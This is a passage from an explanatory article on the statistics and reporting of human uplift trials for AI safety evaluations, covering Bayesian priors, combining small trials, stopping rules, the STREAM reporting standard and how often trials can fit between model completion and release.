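A Bayesian analysis provides that probability, but it needs a prior, which is the probability that researchers gave to the danger before the trial. Here is how an estimate of 5 points would change two different priors:

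| Probability of danger before the trial | After a trial with 40 people | After a trial with 240 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 37% | 4% |

After the trial with 40 people, someone with a prior of 10 percent would release the model without restrictions, and someone with a prior of 50 percent would restrict it, even though they agree about the data and the downsides of each choice. Critics of Bayesian decisions object that the prior determines the decision, and they are right for a trial this small. After a trial with 240 people, both would release the model.

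But a fixed rule doesn't avoid the problem, because it implies a prior too. Someone who considers a missed danger ten times as bad as an unnecessary restriction, but restricts the model only if p is below 0.05, acts as if the chance of danger before the trial was under 2 percent. Researchers can at least make the choice visible by fixing several priors in advance and reporting the decision under each.

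Forecasts are one source of priors. In his post for METR, Luca Righetti recommends recording predictions before a trial as a reference point for its results. But forecasts can be badly wrong, as they were for the trial by Hong and colleagues.

### Combining several small trials

Four trials with 40 people each are as informative as one trial with 160 only if they measure the same effect. Suppose their estimates are 2, 5, 7 and 14 points, each with a standard error of 4.7. The average is 7 points. If the true effect is the same in all four, the 95 percent interval for it runs from 2 to 12.

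A hierarchical meta-analysis allows the true effect to differ between trials, much as a mixed model allows for differences between people. The four estimates have a variance of 26. Chance within each trial accounts for 22.5 of this, leaving 3.5, so the true effects appear to have an SD of about 1.9 points. But four trials are too few to estimate an SD precisely, and the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 18 points. An interval for the combined effect that allows for this uncertainty runs from −1 to 15 points, so the significance of the combined result depends on assuming that the trials measured the same effect.

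That assumption is more plausible when trials use the same tasks and control conditions. Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that organisations build a shared library of tasks, so that none has to pay for all of them, and agree on standard control conditions for common settings. The library would probably have to stay private, since AI developers could otherwise train models on the tasks, even by accident.

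Keeping the control condition the same across trials is difficult because the internet changes. McCaslin and colleagues note that search engines increasingly include AI, and that some researchers therefore limit the control arm to resources like those available online in 2023. This keeps trials comparable, but people now have better alternatives to the model being tested. Researchers could instead compare each new model with the latest alternative, but an interviewee of Paskov and colleagues likened this to boiling a frog, because every step looks small while people's total capability rises a great deal. A small trial can usually include only one control arm, so researchers should choose the alternative that their safety threshold refers to.

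Comparing the AI arms of different trials can mislead even when the tasks are identical. Suppose people average 50 points with an old model and 30 without it. In a later trial with more capable recruits or a longer time limit, people average 60 with a new model and 42 without it. The new model's users scored 10 points higher, but its uplift is 18 points, compared with 20 for the old one. Comparing the uplifts is more reliable, but it can still mislead because the new recruits may also be better at using AI.

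Comparing uplifts from two separate trials is also imprecise. If each uplift has a standard error of 4.7 points, the standard error of the difference between them is 6.7 points, and the two trials can detect only a difference of about 19 points. Researchers can address both problems by including the old model in the new trial. With 20 people randomly assigned to each model, the detectable difference is 13 points, and both groups come from the same pool of recruits and have the same time limit.

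Anyone relying on a single trial should expect later trials to find a smaller effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that effects in the social and behavioural sciences typically shrink by more than half when other researchers repeat a study.

### When to stop recruiting

Researchers who recruit in batches may want to look at the results along the way. If they test for an effect after every ten of the 40 people and stop as soon as they find one, an AI with no effect will appear to have one about 13 percent of the time rather than 5 percent.

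A stopping rule fixed in advance prevents this. With four looks at the data, researchers could require a p-value below 0.018 each time. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires very strong evidence at the first look and a p-value below 0.043 at the last, so it reduces the power of the full trial very little. When a trial stops early because of a large effect, its estimate tends to be too high. In a safety trial, researchers could stop early if the danger is clear but declare a model safe only after all 40 people have finished.

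Researchers can also look at the data without comparing the arms. After the first 20 people, they could calculate the SD of all the scores combined. If it is closer to 22.5 than to 15, they would recruit 90 people instead of 40. This barely affects the false positive rate because they haven't seen which arm is ahead. It also makes the trial less dependent on the pilot.

### What a report should contain

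Readers can check a small trial, or combine it with others, only if the report includes the following:

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| People per arm, including those who dropped out | To calculate the uncertainty and see whether the arms are still comparable |
| How researchers recruited people, and their knowledge of the subject and of AI | To judge whom the result applies to |
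| Every person's score on each task, by arm | To find influential participants, estimate ρ and combine trials |
| Whether ± means an SD, an SE or a confidence interval | To interpret any published average |
| Time limit, permitted tools, model version and safeguards | To compare the trial with others |
| Analysis plan, thresholds and stopping rule, with the date of registration | To check that nobody chose them after seeing the results |

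Most of these items appear in STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025. Its 28 criteria formally cover only tests of the model alone. Under STREAM, developers who compare a model with people should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and the time and resources they had. Developers also have to label measures of uncertainty, state which results would have changed their conclusion, and say whether they registered this in advance. The preliminary guidance on uplift trials adds the participants' AI training and experience, and a clear statement of what the trial has the power to show.

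STREAM asks for summary statistics such as the mean and maximum, but it should also ask for individual scores. A trial with two arms of ten people and one task per person has only 20 scores to report. If Anthropic had published the individual scores from its planning trial, readers would not have to guess what "± 13%" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends sharing data on individual participants.

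Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold scores, because scores reveal nothing about how to carry out a task. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers share sensitive details with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body.

Even a registered threshold can be ambiguous. In one of STREAM's model examples, a fictional developer lists five warning signs in advance and agrees to raise the model's risk level if at least three occur. One sign is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices. The example doesn't specify whether this sign occurs only if the estimate reaches 30 points, or whenever the developer can't rule out an uplift that large. In a small trial, these two rules can lead to opposite decisions.

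### Do developers report these details?

The best evidence comes from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), which compared three safety reports from spring 2025 with STREAM's 23 criteria. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report even partly met the other seven, which include giving an example question and stating what would have disproved the conclusions.

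The companies left out different information, so each could improve its reporting considerably by including what the others already report. For one virology test, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but no labelled intervals.

The comparison probably makes the industry look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues deliberately chose unusually detailed reports. However, the companies wrote those reports before STREAM existed. All three reviewers helped to write STREAM, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

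The comparison doesn't cover uplift trials, but Anthropic's reports on its uplift trials suggest some improvement. In 2025 it gave only a range for the size of its planning groups, but in April 2026 it gave the exact size of each group in its protocol trial. The problem extends beyond safety reports. *Position*, a review of 115 comparisons between AI models and people, found that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure the differences reliably.

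### What practitioners propose

Several proposals from the interviews by Paskov and colleagues would reduce variation unrelated to the model. Developers could guarantee researchers a fixed version of a model for the whole trial, so everyone in the AI arm gets the same help. To keep the control arm from using AI, researchers could lend participants restricted laptops, monitor their use or schedule the two arms at different times.

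Researchers could also offer an amnesty after the trial, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. This would show how common cheating was, but researchers shouldn't simply exclude the people who confess. If those who struggled most were also the most likely to use AI secretly, removing them would make the control arm look stronger and hide some of the uplift. Keeping them would also make uplift look smaller, because they had help from AI. Researchers should report the results with and without these participants and treat neither as exact.

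One interviewee pointed out that companies often release products to some customers before others, and could choose the order at random. This would be a cheap way to get a large sample, which is the best remedy for differences between people. The method suits questions about productivity better than questions about misuse, because measuring misuse this way would require waiting to see which customers build a weapon.

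### Careful trials and fast releases

A laboratory trial takes many weeks, but companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during the trial by Hong and colleagues. In his post for METR, Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from any release. Companies would still run automated tests on each new model, and the trials would show how well those tests predict what people can do with a model's help.

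He adds the condition that companies must be able to reverse their decisions. If a trial shows that a model that a company offers only through its own service is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. It can't do that once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. Even when a release is reversible, the proposal allows some months of higher risk, so it works only if misuse in that time is unlikely or the harm would be limited.

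Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of developing some leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year of focused work. He says that most costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward. That is true if the same participants can use several models, but then the trial can't show how much each model helped. Measuring two models separately requires another arm, and splitting the 153 participants into three equal arms instead of two would make the standard error of each comparison with the control arm about 22 percent larger.

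He also mentions a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting people as new models appear. Researchers would not have to start from scratch each time, but they would need new control participants throughout. Otherwise, people's growing experience with AI and changes in the internet would look like progress in the models. Researchers would also need a rule, set in advance, for when they have enough data on each model.

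A small written trial is much faster and could fit between a model's completion and its release if the company has already prepared the tasks and recruited participants. It could share tasks with the larger trials, so that researchers learn how well its results predict laboratory performance. But a fast trial is useful only if the company has time to act on the results. STREAM asks developers to state how much time their safety teams had to consider the results before release, and Righetti advises developers to prepare safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.
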